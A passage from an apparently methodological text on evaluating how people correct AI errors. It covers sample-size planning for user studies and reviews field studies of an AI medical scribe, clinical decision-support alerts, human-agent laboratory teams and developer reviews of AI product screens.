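Earlier factorial studies, such as the sports-email experiments, had about 30 people per group. With a yes-or-no outcome, a study of that size has about a one in three chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, and about a one in five chance of detecting a 20-point interaction. It is more likely to detect an overall effect of explanations, because that comparison combines three groups on each side. Seven-point ratings also carry more information than yes-or-no answers. But failing to find an interaction with groups this small is still weak evidence that there is none.

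The evaluator can reduce the numbers by giving each person several errors to correct. Ten errors from one person are worth less than one error from each of ten people, because some people are better at the task than others. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results and m is the number of errors each person handles, the number of people becomes:

people per group = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m

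If each person is given ten errors and the correlation is .2, the evaluator needs 28 people instead of 97, and 55 instead of 194. To allow for one person in five missing the delayed test, the evaluator should recruit 69 per group instead of 55. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study has measured it. The errors should also come from a large pool, since a study that gives everyone the same ten errors may show only how people handle those ten.

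The rate of broken outputs needs a separate calculation because breakages are rare. If none of 100 correct outputs breaks, the true breakage rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct outputs with no breakages.

Few studies of explanations plan their sample size in this way. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) compares 26 papers that justified their sample size with 194 that did not, and the 26 had significantly larger samples. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the median user study at leading conferences such as CHI had 20 participants.

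The number of participants a study needs depends on the task. Using results from its own pilot study, *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculates that comparing six conditions would take 154 people on a dataset of German loan applicants and 22,395 on another dataset. The second number is so large partly because the conditions barely differed in the pilot. Whatever the sample size, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends reporting how many people were in each group, exactly what they saw and which statistical test the researchers used.

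### Field studies that counted corrections

Field studies can cover what experiments leave out, such as whether busy people report errors and whether anyone acts on the reports. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) followed 107 comments that clinicians made about Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, between September and December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which develops Hyperscribe.

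One clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a different speech-recognition service. Complaints of this kind then fell to two, so a report about one patient improved the notes of others. An evaluator would also want to know whether anyone corrected that patient's record.

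Error reports fell from 78.6% of the comments in September to 30.0% in December, which Shah and colleagues treat as evidence that the process works. The evidence is weak because there was no control group, and the share would also fall if clinicians gave up on reporting errors or gave more praise. The percentages are consistent with totals as small as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The published list of outcomes contains six improvements and seven cases of "customer education", in which the team decided that the system was working as designed.

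The company also tested each new version on 823 consultations before release, which is a good way to catch broken outputs. Changes to the prompts and the program's structure left the median score at 83% to 84%. The score rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer language models, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably contributed more than the other changes. The fixes may still have solved the problems that clinicians complained about, but the rise in the score is not evidence that they did.

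*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) has a comparison group, although here the AI system flags the clinicians' errors. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a serious alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. After the clinics made the tool more reliable and encouraged its use, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. A bank could similarly measure its loan officers' corrections by recording how many known errors remain at the end of each case.

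In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), people and AI agents ran real laboratory experiments together, and the researchers recorded who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections needed only a clarification, so counting corrections would have overstated how much the team repaired. The log also shows what the human contributed. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure, and the agents then found and corrected the bias that caused the drift.

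In the main study by Anderson and colleagues, three teams of developers reviewed their own AI products from the point of view of an imagined user. They found 83 problems with the information on the screen and fixed 47. None of the teams considered that the user might doubt the AI's output until the researchers added a question about it. One team, whose product warns wine growers of frost damage, then realised that its screen gave users nothing to do if they doubted its output. "The assumption is that you believe me," a team member said. In a test of that product, growers would have submitted no corrections, however many errors they had noticed.
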